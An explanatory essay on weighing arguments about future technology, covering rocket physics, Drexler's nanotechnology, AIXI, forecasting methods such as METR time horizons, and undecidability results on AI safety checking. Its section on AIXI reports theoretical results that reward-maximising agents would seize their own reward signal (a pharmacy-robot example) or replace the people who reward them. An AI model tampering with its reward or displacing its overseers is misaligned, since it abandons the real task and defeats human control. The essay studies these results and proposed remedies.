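Careful arithmetic can also lead to a wrong conclusion. In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a professor and popular science writer, argued that shooting anything at the Moon was "basically impossible". He reasoned that a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles a second to escape the Earth, and that at this speed each gram has 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine, which he called "our most violent explosive", releases less than 1,500 calories per gram, so it has only a tenth of the energy it would need to escape the Earth, even with nothing to carry. Arthur C. Clarke refuted this argument in *Profiles of the Future*, which Arsov (2025) quotes at length in *Quotes*.

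Bickerton's figures were sound, but he wrongly assumed that a rocket's fuel has to escape from the Earth too. Clarke pointed out that a rocket burns its fuel and leaves it behind, so many grams of fuel can give their energy to one gram of payload. He also noted that a rocket doesn't need a violent explosive, and that kerosene with liquid oxygen releases much more energy per gram than nitroglycerine. This second correction would not be enough to answer Bickerton by itself, because even hydrogen and oxygen, one of the best chemical combinations, release only about 3,000 calories per gram.

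The rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, gives the amount of fuel needed. A rocket speeds up by throwing gas backwards, and the early fuel has to speed up all the later fuel as well as the payload. Adding up these small pushes gives:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so the starting mass divided by the final mass equals e^(speed gained ÷ exhaust speed). Kerosene and liquid oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres a second, and escaping Earth takes about 11.2. The ratio is e^3.73, or about 42. If we ignore air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb, a rocket that weighs 42 tonnes on the ground has 1 tonne left when it reaches escape speed.

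That last tonne has to include the empty tanks and the engines. If these weigh a tenth as much as the fuel, 41 tonnes of fuel need about 4 tonnes of hardware, and the rocket never reaches escape speed. Someone who assumed that a rocket must stay in one piece could therefore produce another proof of impossibility, using better physics than Bickerton's. Engineers solve this problem by dropping the empty tanks on the way up. With three stages, each has to supply a third of the speed, so each burns about 71% of the mass it starts with and discards another 7% as hardware, leaving 22% for the next stage. After three stages, about 1% is left as payload. A rocket of roughly 100 tonnes can thus send 1 tonne away from the Earth, or somewhat less because of air resistance and gravity. The Soviet probe Lunik II, which reached the Moon in 1959, was a half-ton payload launched with several hundred tons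 of propellant.

Bickerton could have found this in Goddard's *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919). Goddard began the calculations published there in 1912–13, before he had done any experiments, by assuming that a rocket burning smokeless powder could reach 50% efficiency. A later editor's note to Goddard's *That Moon Rocket Proposition* (1921) records that he flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in March 1926, the year of Bickerton's paper. It rose only 41 feet, so the flight would not have persuaded many people. In 1935 a New Zealand newspaper column, *Random Notes*, was still repeating the energy argument, with dynamite in place of nitroglycerine.

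Bickerton had actually proved that no explosive can throw the whole of itself off the Earth. He mistook this for a proof about all rockets because he did not notice that he was picturing only one kind of design. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. Someone might calculate that a language model cannot take in a million patient records at once, and conclude that no AI system could manage a hospital's records. The calculation may be correct, but it does not rule out a system that looks up each record when it needs it.

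### Agents that take over their own reward

Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to apply exploratory engineering to AI safety. Engineers can test only the systems they have, so the two proposed predicting the hazards of whole classes of future systems from their mathematical structure. They admit that this goes a bit beyond Drexler's definition of the term.

The main example is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to maximize its total reward. It doesn't know at first which world it is in, so it considers every computable world, each represented by a program that turns actions into observations and rewards. A program n bits long gets a starting weight of 2^-n, so simple worlds count for more than complicated ones. A 10-bit program, for example, gets about a thousand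 times the weight of a 20-bit one. As observations come in, the agent lowers the weight of programs that predicted them badly. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the programs by weight.

No computer can run AIXI. One reason is that some of the programs it would have to consider never finish, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no method can determine which ones. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore leave the original AIXI out of exploratory engineering and rely on finite versions of it. A rough approximation of AIXI has played Pac-Man.

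In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved that several kinds of AIXI-like agent will take direct control of their own inputs if they can, because the agent's formula contains the reward number but not what the designers meant it to measure. Suppose a pharmacy robot receives a reward between 0 and 1 every hour, according to the share of prescriptions it fills correctly, and averages 0.9. Suppose it could also spend ten hours without reward taking control of the reward signal, then hold it at 1 from then on. Over H hours, filling prescriptions yields a total reward of 0.9H and tampering yields H − 10, so tampering yields more reward for any robot that plans more than 100 hours ahead.

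This behaviour is called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains, even to the exclusion of eating. Daniel Dewey reached the related result that an agent that depends on people for its rewards will seek to replace those people with a mechanism that delivers them more reliably.

All of these researchers also looked for remedies. Ring and Orseau found that an agent whose only goal is to gain knowledge has no reason to fake its inputs, because it would learn nothing from fake inputs. In 2012, Hibbard proposed defining the agent's goal in terms of its internal model of the world instead of a reward signal. The pharmacy robot would then rate a plan by how many patients its model predicts will get the right medicine. Tampering would score badly because the model predicts that patients would go without. This approach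 requires the agent to know something about its environment in advance, and somebody has to define "the right medicine" in terms of a model that the robot may have largely learned for itself.

Dewey's remedy was a class of agents called value learners, which start out not knowing what people want and treat some of their observations as evidence about it. This is an improvement, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because the designers still have to decide what counts as evidence. If they count a patient's signature as proof of satisfaction, the robot has a reason to collect signatures.

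### What a model with unlimited computation can show

Muehlhauser and Hibbard say that their results do not depend on infinite computation, which is true but less reassuring than it sounds. An agent that considered every program of up to 1,000 bits would have about 10^301 of them to get through, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Drexler rejects devices that need impossibly strong materials, and by the same standard he would have to reject this one. A finite version of AIXI is therefore no evidence that anyone could build a machine with its abilities. (The human brain is much better evidence that general intelligence is physically possible.)

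The wireheading results are a different sort of claim, about any agent that chooses its actions to maximise a reward signal, can alter that signal, and can work out that altering it would increase the reward. Faster computers will not fix this problem, because it comes from the agent's goal. The best reason to study models with unbounded computation is that theorists can use them to find out which problems would remain however good the hardware became.

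It is harder to say whether a real system meets the conditions. A weak agent might never discover that tampering is possible. And a system trained with rewards does not necessarily choose its actions by predicting future reward. Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward in the past, so a system that never had a chance to tamper may not have developed a tendency to do so. Anyone who applies the theorem to a particular language model has to show that the model chooses actions the way the theorem assumes.

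A solution that works on an idealised computer can also fail to carry over to a real one. An idealised chess computer plays perfectly by following every possible line to the end of the game. This shows that perfect chess is computable, but it is little help to a program that has ten seconds to move. A safety method that needed an agent to weigh every possible world would have the same limitation until someone found a substitute that needed much less computation.

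Muehlhauser and Hibbard defend AIXI as the first model of intelligent behaviour across many domains that was specified completely enough to prove things about. They compare it with the theoretical models that Butler Lampson used in 1973 to identify the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on. Computer security researchers then took up the problem. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that some experts doubt that approximating AIXI will lead to human-level AI, and the strongest systems of 2026 did not come from that approach. This counts heavily against AIXI as a blueprint, but less against the work on wireheading, since companies train language models with rewards too. Such results are a good source of faults to test for in a real system, but weak evidence that the system has them.

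### Drexler and Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Freitas and Merkle quote him as saying in October 2000 that scientists who call something impossible are "probably wrong", and in September 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

An article from the Foundation for Economic Education describes Smalley's main objection, known as the "fat-finger" argument. Smalley argued that a machine that builds things atom by atom would need molecular fingers to grasp a single atom and put it in place, and that nobody could make a stable, usable pair. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. Smalley, like Bickerton, had refuted a design he came up with himself. In Drexler's designs, the machine carries a reactive molecule to the right spot, and an ordinary chemical reaction attaches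 it. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, already work somewhat like this, positioning molecular building blocks one after another in a programmed order.

In 2003 Drexler and Smalley debated in *Chemical & Engineering News*, and Smalley made a better objection. He accepted that ribosomes and enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that they do it in water and that such chemistry does not produce steel or silicon crystals. He asked what would control the reactions in a machine that worked without water. Drexler answered that the machine would control them by position, keeping reactive molecules apart until they were exactly where they should react. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended, since many neighbouring atoms have to move in the right way too.

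Phoenix, who worked for a group that studied molecular manufacturing, argues that a scientist who can't point to a specific error in Drexler's calculations should say "I don't know". That is a fair standard for anyone who calls the technology impossible, as Smalley did without proving it. But a critic who says only that the design has not been shown to work doesn't need to find an error. If the whole factory depends on certain reactions and there is no adequate calculation for them, Drexler does not yet have the one positive example he needs.

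Drexler's designs also leave out how to build the first machine, as he acknowledges. This doesn't weaken the claim that such factories are physically possible, although it would ruin a claim that they are coming soon. If the reactions in the designs don't work, however, the factories are not possible.

The dispute was never clearly settled. A National Academy of Sciences review concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or efficiency of such systems. Open Philanthropy later found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible. Even critics accept part of the case. Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* agrees that machines can work at the scale of single molecules, since living cells are full of them. The lack of a working factory does little to settle the dispute either. In the 2003 debate, which Freitas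 and Merkle quote, Drexler said that the goal needed a coordinated engineering effort and that belief in its infeasibility had held up progress.

The question matters to some arguments about AI because people who worry about a hostile AI system sometimes suppose that it could use Drexler's factories to multiply its power quickly. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* avoids the chemistry by pointing to animals, which turn air and simple feed into more animals and can double in as little as one to three days. This argument is stronger because animals exist, so the process is known to work. However, animals that an AI system designs and steers by remote control are still only a design on paper, and a less detailed one than Drexler's.

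### Questions to put to a paper design

- What known law or tested result supports each step? If a plan for an AI pharmacist needs a learning method that nobody has found, it is a forecast and not yet a design.
- Which step is the hardest, and where is the calculation for it? Long and careful work on the easy parts can hide a gap, and a reader who knows the field should be able to say where to look.
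- How wrong can the estimates be before the design fails? Feynman could afford to be wrong by a factor of two. A design that works only if every estimate is exact shows very little.
- If one component fails, is there another that could replace it, and would the same mistake sink both?
- Does the design need more computation, data or energy than anyone could supply?
- Is the claim that such a machine could exist, that people could build it, or that they will build it by some date? A design may support the claim about existence and leave the others untouched.
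- Has anyone who wanted the design to fail examined it closely? Introducing a debate between Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy (1990), the editor Kevin Kelly wrote that critiques of the science behind nanotechnology had been "nonexistent in the public discourse". *Engines of Creation* had been out for four years by then.
- When a critic says that the design cannot work, is the critic talking about this design? Bickerton's rocket carried all its fuel to the Moon, and nobody had proposed building one like that.

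## Arguing that a system will succeed when its method is unknown

Most claims about future AI systems come with no design to check. For example, nobody has published a plan for a machine that would outdo every human scientist, yet some well-informed people expect one within a few years. Exploratory engineering starts from a design, so it can't support their view. They argue from the skill the system would have, from the existence of human brains, or from trends in what AI systems can already do.

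### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Early in his career, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection of the editor John Campbell's rejection: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out exactly what a much cleverer character would do, an author would have to be that clever too.

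Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who wrote most of Arbital's entries on alignment, named this predicament Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge. It means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure how things will turn out. Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that people who write a superhuman chess program therefore lose the ability to predict its exact moves unaided. Deep Blue's programmers still knew that its moves would be aimed at winning.

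Arbital uses a thought experiment to show that this knowledge is more than a vague forecast of the moves. Suppose a spectator gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move to which the spectator gave a 1% chance is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but probably a good move that the spectator overlooked if Deep Blue makes it.

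Chess players put numbers on this kind of confidence with Elo ratings, which rise when a player does better than expected and fall when a player does worse. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player rated d points above an opponent has:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, which *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), a blog post about measuring chess skill, also reports. A lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula doesn't describe how the stronger player plays, so someone who knows nothing about chess can forecast a match from the two players' ratings, even if the players have never met.

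The forecast fails in games where a weaker player can always force a draw. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the game can do this, so a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any person) would average 0.5 points per game against a careful ten-year-old. Arbital accepts that the argument may fail where a task is so simple and closed that people already know the best play. Chess may also be such a game. According to *Depth of Satisficing* in 2015, the best programs were arguably close to perfection. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, even a perfect program would seldom beat them.

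Skill can't make up for every disadvantage either. A lone king can't give checkmate, so even the best chess program will never win when it has only a king.

The bigger problem is that most of the tasks people worry about have nothing like an Elo rating. A rating depends on a record of games against rated opponents, and no AI system has a comparable record of running hospitals or overthrowing governments. Skill at one task can also be a poor guide to skill at another, as with Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess but couldn't play draughts.

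This makes the argument easy to abuse. If a sceptic asks how a superintelligence would do something seemingly impossible, a proponent can always answer, "it would find a way you haven't thought of". In the discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 post on artificial general intelligence, one participant accepted that even a superintelligence might fail to break some ciphers, but asked why that would matter if it could take the owner of a bitcoin wallet, and the computer, apart atom by atom. Another participant replied that such claims are very hard to argue with once one has assumed that the technology is possible, that a few attempts would be enough, and that the planet has enough computing power.

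The best reply to this objection is that the chess argument does not support claims like the one about atoms. The argument applies only when there is a record of relative skill at the task, the rules of the task permit the predicted outcome, and performance better than the human level is possible. It then yields a forecast that can turn out wrong, as it would have if Deep Blue had kept losing. There is no record of anything taking people apart atom by atom, so that claim needs calculations like Drexler's.

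The argument is valid against one kind of overconfidence. Suppose a hospital's security staff trust their network because they can't think of a way in. If an AI system has repeatedly broken into networks that equally good staff thought were safe, the hospital staff's failure to think of a way in is only weak evidence that their network is safe. They should expect the system to get in, even though they don't know how it would.

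### Arguing from brains and evolution

Human brains show that general intelligence is physically possible, and evolution shows that a process with no understanding of intelligence can produce it. *10 quick takes about AGI* concludes that evolution sets an upper limit on how hard the necessary algorithms are to discover. It argues that they can't be too complicated, because trial and error by mutation fit them into a brain of about a thousand cubic centimetres that runs on about 10 watts.

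A commenter on the post objected that evolution's success shows only that the discovery is possible, not that it is easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a subtler problem in 2012. Only intelligent species ask how intelligence evolved, so every species that asks will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, even if it failed on a trillion others. They suggested looking at abilities that evolved more than once, such as problem-solving in crows and octopuses, since the species asking need not have descended from either.

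In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this kind of argument to forecast dates. Cotra's draft report, usually called "biological anchors", estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when somebody would be able to pay for it.

One anchor was the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, it does about 10^24 in a billion seconds, or by the age of 32. Another anchor was the computation done by all the animals that have lived since nervous systems appeared, perhaps 10^41 operations. The second figure is 10^17 times the first, or about 56 doublings. Even if the computation a company could afford doubled every year, switching from one anchor to the other would move the predicted date by about 56 years.

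Cotra gave the lifetime anchor 5% of the weight and evolution 10%. Most of the rest went to estimates in between. For these, Cotra assumed a neural network that does roughly as much computation per second as a brain and estimated how much training it would need. After allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, Cotra got a median date of about 2050.

Yudkowsky criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. An unknown design need not use resources as the brain does. It might need far less computation than evolution used, because engineers can think ahead, or far more than a child's brain uses, because their method is clumsy. Yudkowsky also noted that in 1988 the roboticist Hans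 Moravec had compared computers with the brain to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the report to bound the date, not pinpoint it. If nobody finds a cleverer method, people can still train a brain-sized network by brute force once they can afford to, and a cleverer method would only bring the date forward. Karnofsky therefore agreed that such AI might come well before 2050. This is close to Drexler's practice of claiming only that a machine can do *at least* so much. But Karnofsky's claim had weaker support, because Drexler could calculate how stiff a part would be, while nobody in 2021 could calculate whether a brain-sized network, trained in the usual way, would be generally intelligent.

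The forecasts have since moved, mostly to earlier dates. In 2022 Cotra brought the median forward to 2040, partly because an AI system that only sped up AI research might be enough to set off the wider transformation. This fits both Yudkowsky's complaint that 2050 was too late and Karnofsky's reading of 2050 as a late bound, so it doesn't settle their dispute. The lifetime anchor has come closer to being tested. In 2022 Google trained its language model PaLM with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, more than a brain performs in 32 years by Cotra's estimate. PaLM did not transform the economy, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022.

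*10 quick takes about AGI* proposes another brain-based estimate, which counts the neurons that do things AI systems can already do. If they made up 20% of the total, human-level AI would need about five times the computation of current systems. But the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. By this method, a machine that could do only what the cerebellum does would be about 80% of the way to human-level intelligence, even though it couldn't hold a conversation.

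### Extending a measured trend

Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and has been forecasting from a different quantity, the length of task that an AI system can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. For most tasks, the length is the average time taken by those who succeed, though some lengths are estimates. An AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The system's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

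The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the task in place of the opponent. A system has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A system with a 27-hour horizon would then complete about 80% of tasks that take people just under seven hours, and about 96% of one-hour tasks.

The 27 hours in a 27-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than someone who already knows it. A system's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always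 failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025.

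If the trend continues, the horizon would double about 3.3 times in a year (12 ÷ 3.6), growing by a factor of about 10 (2^3.3). It would therefore be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027.

The answer depends heavily on which past period one extrapolates from. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would give only 89 hours. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) found that the doubling time had already dropped from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of computing spending. By November, this slowdown had not happened.

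Even people who work closely with the data find it hard to know when to change their minds. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts for software much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January guess, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

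Several things could break the extrapolation to 270 hours:

- Very long tasks may be harder for AI than the trend implies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows what lies between 27 hours and 270.
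- The human times may be wrong. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that such problems move the doubling time by less than 10% but could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that large would put a 27-hour system anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.
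- Testers may run out of tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. For tasks of 270 hours it would take 27,000 hours, more than 13 years of full-time work for one person.
- Growth may run into a shortage of money, chips, electricity or ideas. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a 1960 model that fitted past population growth and, when extended, gave an infinite world population by 2026.
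- Growth may also speed up. If AI systems shortened the doubling time to 1.8 months by helping with AI research, a year would bring a hundredfold increase.

There is some evidence that AI development has sped up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

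### From test tasks to real work

Even a perfectly reliable trend in METR's tasks might not extend to other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train a model on millions of attempts. METR's November tests also included work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

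*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend in METR's time horizons with figures from inside AI companies. Naam used horizons at 80% success and estimated METR's from models' scores on an index of other benchmarks. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own research work and 41 times as long as Google's.

Some of this gap may come from the 80% standard, because researchers sometimes give an AI system a task that nobody could do. If 15% of tasks are like that, the system has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The gap looks smaller at a standard of around 50%. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its systems completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a horizon of somewhat under three hours, about a tenth of METR's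 27. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's number as the length of job one can hand over at work, but OpenAI's own figures also show fast improvement.

Forecasters with much the same evidence disagree about how much it shows. Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics impressed him, as models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 had advanced to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

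The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was little evidence that AI systems could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replied that they had solved a Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it less than mathematics does. A mathematician wants to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants a training recipe that works. This is a good argument, but a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while finding out whether a recipe works at full scale can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. AI research also includes designing good tests, and the models failed at that.

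The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts it above 50%. Both thought the difference mattered less than the need for a plan. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, ten years after Patel's date for matching the best experts in every field. Part of that gap may exist because the dates are for different milestones. A system could match every expert before anyone had built the robots and won the permissions needed to replace all workers.

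Erdil also predicted that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If these predictions fail, that would suggest that even the more cautious forecaster expected too much, though success would fit Patel's view as well.

### The same claim, argued three ways

Suppose a company announces that its AI system will run a hospital pharmacy alone by the end of 2028, but gives no details of the design.

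| Argument | What it could support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Greater skill | If the system has a long record of beating pharmacists at spotting dangerous drug combinations, it will probably catch some that they miss. | How it will do at anything without such a record, such as dealing with a confused patient |
| Existing minds | Some physical system can run a pharmacy, because pharmacists do. | Which method will work, what it will cost and when |
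| A measured trend | A rough date for the parts of the job with checkable answers, if growth continues | Whether test results carry over to a busy hospital |

These arguments are about different things, so they can't be joined to show that superintelligence is possible, will arrive in 2030, and would then get whatever it wanted. Brains are evidence that a machine could have human abilities, which is less than superintelligence. METR's trend, used for the 2030 date, is mostly about software. A chess champion reliably beats a beginner, but at a game with fixed rules and equal starting positions. These differences would be easier to notice with a design, because one machine would have to do everything the combined argument claims.

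## Checking an argument from undecidable problems

No program can solve the halting problem. This theorem is sound, but it covers much less than the conclusion some people draw from it, that nobody can ever know whether an AI system is safe.

### From halting to harm

Suppose a company offers a hospital a detector for dangerous software. The company promises that, for any program and any input, the detector will correctly report whether the program will order a lethal dose.

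Anyone who owned this detector could solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, the owner would write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run T on I and ignore the result.
2. Order a lethal dose.

If T halts on I, the new program goes on to order the dose. Otherwise, it never gets that far. The owner only has to give the new program's text to the detector, not run it. A "yes" means that T halts on I, and a "no" means that T runs forever. No program can answer that correctly for every T and I, so the company cannot keep its promise.

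The same proof works for almost any action, not just giving the lethal dose, as long as running T does not cause the action by accident. This is easy to ensure, because the new program can simulate T without any connection to the dispensing machine.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this proof to the action of harming humans. They granted that harm had already been defined precisely enough to program. Even then, no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. Their theorem is correct, but it is about deciding a property of programs, and the title claims more than that.

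### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version, now called Rice's theorem. It covers properties that depend only on a program's input-output behaviour, meaning which inputs it halts on and what it outputs for them. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

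The proof is another reduction. Suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same proof works with "has" and "lacks" swapped, since a method for deciding one also decides the other.) Let Q be a program that has the property. For any T and I, we can write a new program that takes an input, runs T on I, and then runs Q on the input it was given. If T halts on I, the new program behaves exactly like Q, so it has the property. If T runs forever on I, the new program runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property. A method for deciding the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

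The theorem is false without the condition about input-output behaviour. Alfonseca and colleagues leave that condition out when they describe the theorem as covering any property that some programs have and others lack. Fox's counterexample is the property of having exactly ten internal states, which some Turing machines have and others lack, and which anyone can check by counting.

### The engineer and the trolley switch

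Englert and colleagues applied undecidability to machine ethics with a story about an engineer with a criminal past who wrote the software for a railway switch. On a certain date, or after a certain sequence of signals, the software might send a trolley onto a track where people are working. A robot guard has the complete source code and must release the engineer if the software is safe and detain her if it is not. There is always a right choice, and the robot has all the information it needs to determine it, but no algorithm can make the right choice for all possible software.

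The engineer also promises that her software always finishes quickly, in time proportional to the length of the signal it receives. Englert and colleagues proved that the robot's problem is still undecidable, even though the software is now known to halt. The engineer could hide a program T and an input I inside the switch software. When a signal of n symbols arrives, the software runs T on I for n steps. If T has halted by then, the software sends the trolley towards the workers, and otherwise it sets the switch safely. The software always finishes, but a dangerous signal exists exactly when T halts on I. Because the robot has to consider signals of every length, it would have to solve the halting problem.

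The theorem guarantees only that every robot fails on some software, which may be software that nobody would write except to defeat that robot. Englert and colleagues acknowledge that such cases might be rare and artificial. Motherboard's *Does the Halting Problem Mean No Moral Robots* overstated the theorem by reporting it as a barrier that will stop AI programs from correctly determining whether or not to kill. Englert and colleagues also worry that a government could excuse a crime by its autonomous weapons as "provably unavoidable". That would be a bad excuse, because the theorem does not show that any particular failure was unavoidable.

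### What no checker can do

Undecidability rules out a checker that accepts every program, always answers, and is always right about whether the program will ever take a given action. If the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, not even a superintelligence could be such a checker. A law that required one would be impossible to obey.

Undecidability also rules out a weaker checker, one that never approves a dangerous program and eventually approves every safe one, but may run forever on the dangerous ones. If such a checker existed, an inspector could run it alongside the suspect program. Eventually either the program would take the dangerous action or the checker would approve the program, so the inspector would always get the right answer, which is impossible. Any checker that never approves a dangerous program must therefore fail to approve some safe ones.

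### A checker that may answer "don't know"

A checker that fails to approve some safe programs can still be worth using. Suppose a hospital wants to be sure that its dosing software never orders more than 50 milligrams of a certain drug. Its checker approves a program only if the program's sole instruction for placing orders is "order the calculated dose or 50 milligrams, whichever is smaller". For any other program, the checker returns "don't know".

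This checker only has to read the program's text, and it never approves a program that could exceed the limit. It rejects many good programs, including one that orders 10 milligrams for everybody, but a programmer can usually get a rejected program approved by changing one instruction. The hospital can't judge every program, but it doesn't need to, because it can choose to buy only programs that pass.

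Englert and colleagues recommend that regulators require the maker of an AI system to supply a specification, the software, and a machine-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. A computer can check such a proof even when no general method could have found it.

This approach, called formal verification, has worked for some large programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, mentions a proof that an operating system was correctly implemented. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that the approach works for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, but doubt that it could work for a machine whose input is the state of the world. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is about how hard the proofs would be to find, which undecidability does not determine.

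### One particular program

The theorem also does not settle what people can find out about one particular program. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

Alfonseca and colleagues used very small Turing machines to illustrate how hard such questions can be. Among five-state machines that use two symbols and start on a blank tape, the record for the longest run before halting was 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, nobody had proved whether about 40 other machines would halt. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge settled the remaining cases and proved that the record is the maximum. Anyone can now decide whether such a machine halts by running it for 47,176,870 steps.

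Other particular cases may never be settled. Theorists have written a Turing machine with fewer than 750 states that halts only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict one another. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove that from those axioms.

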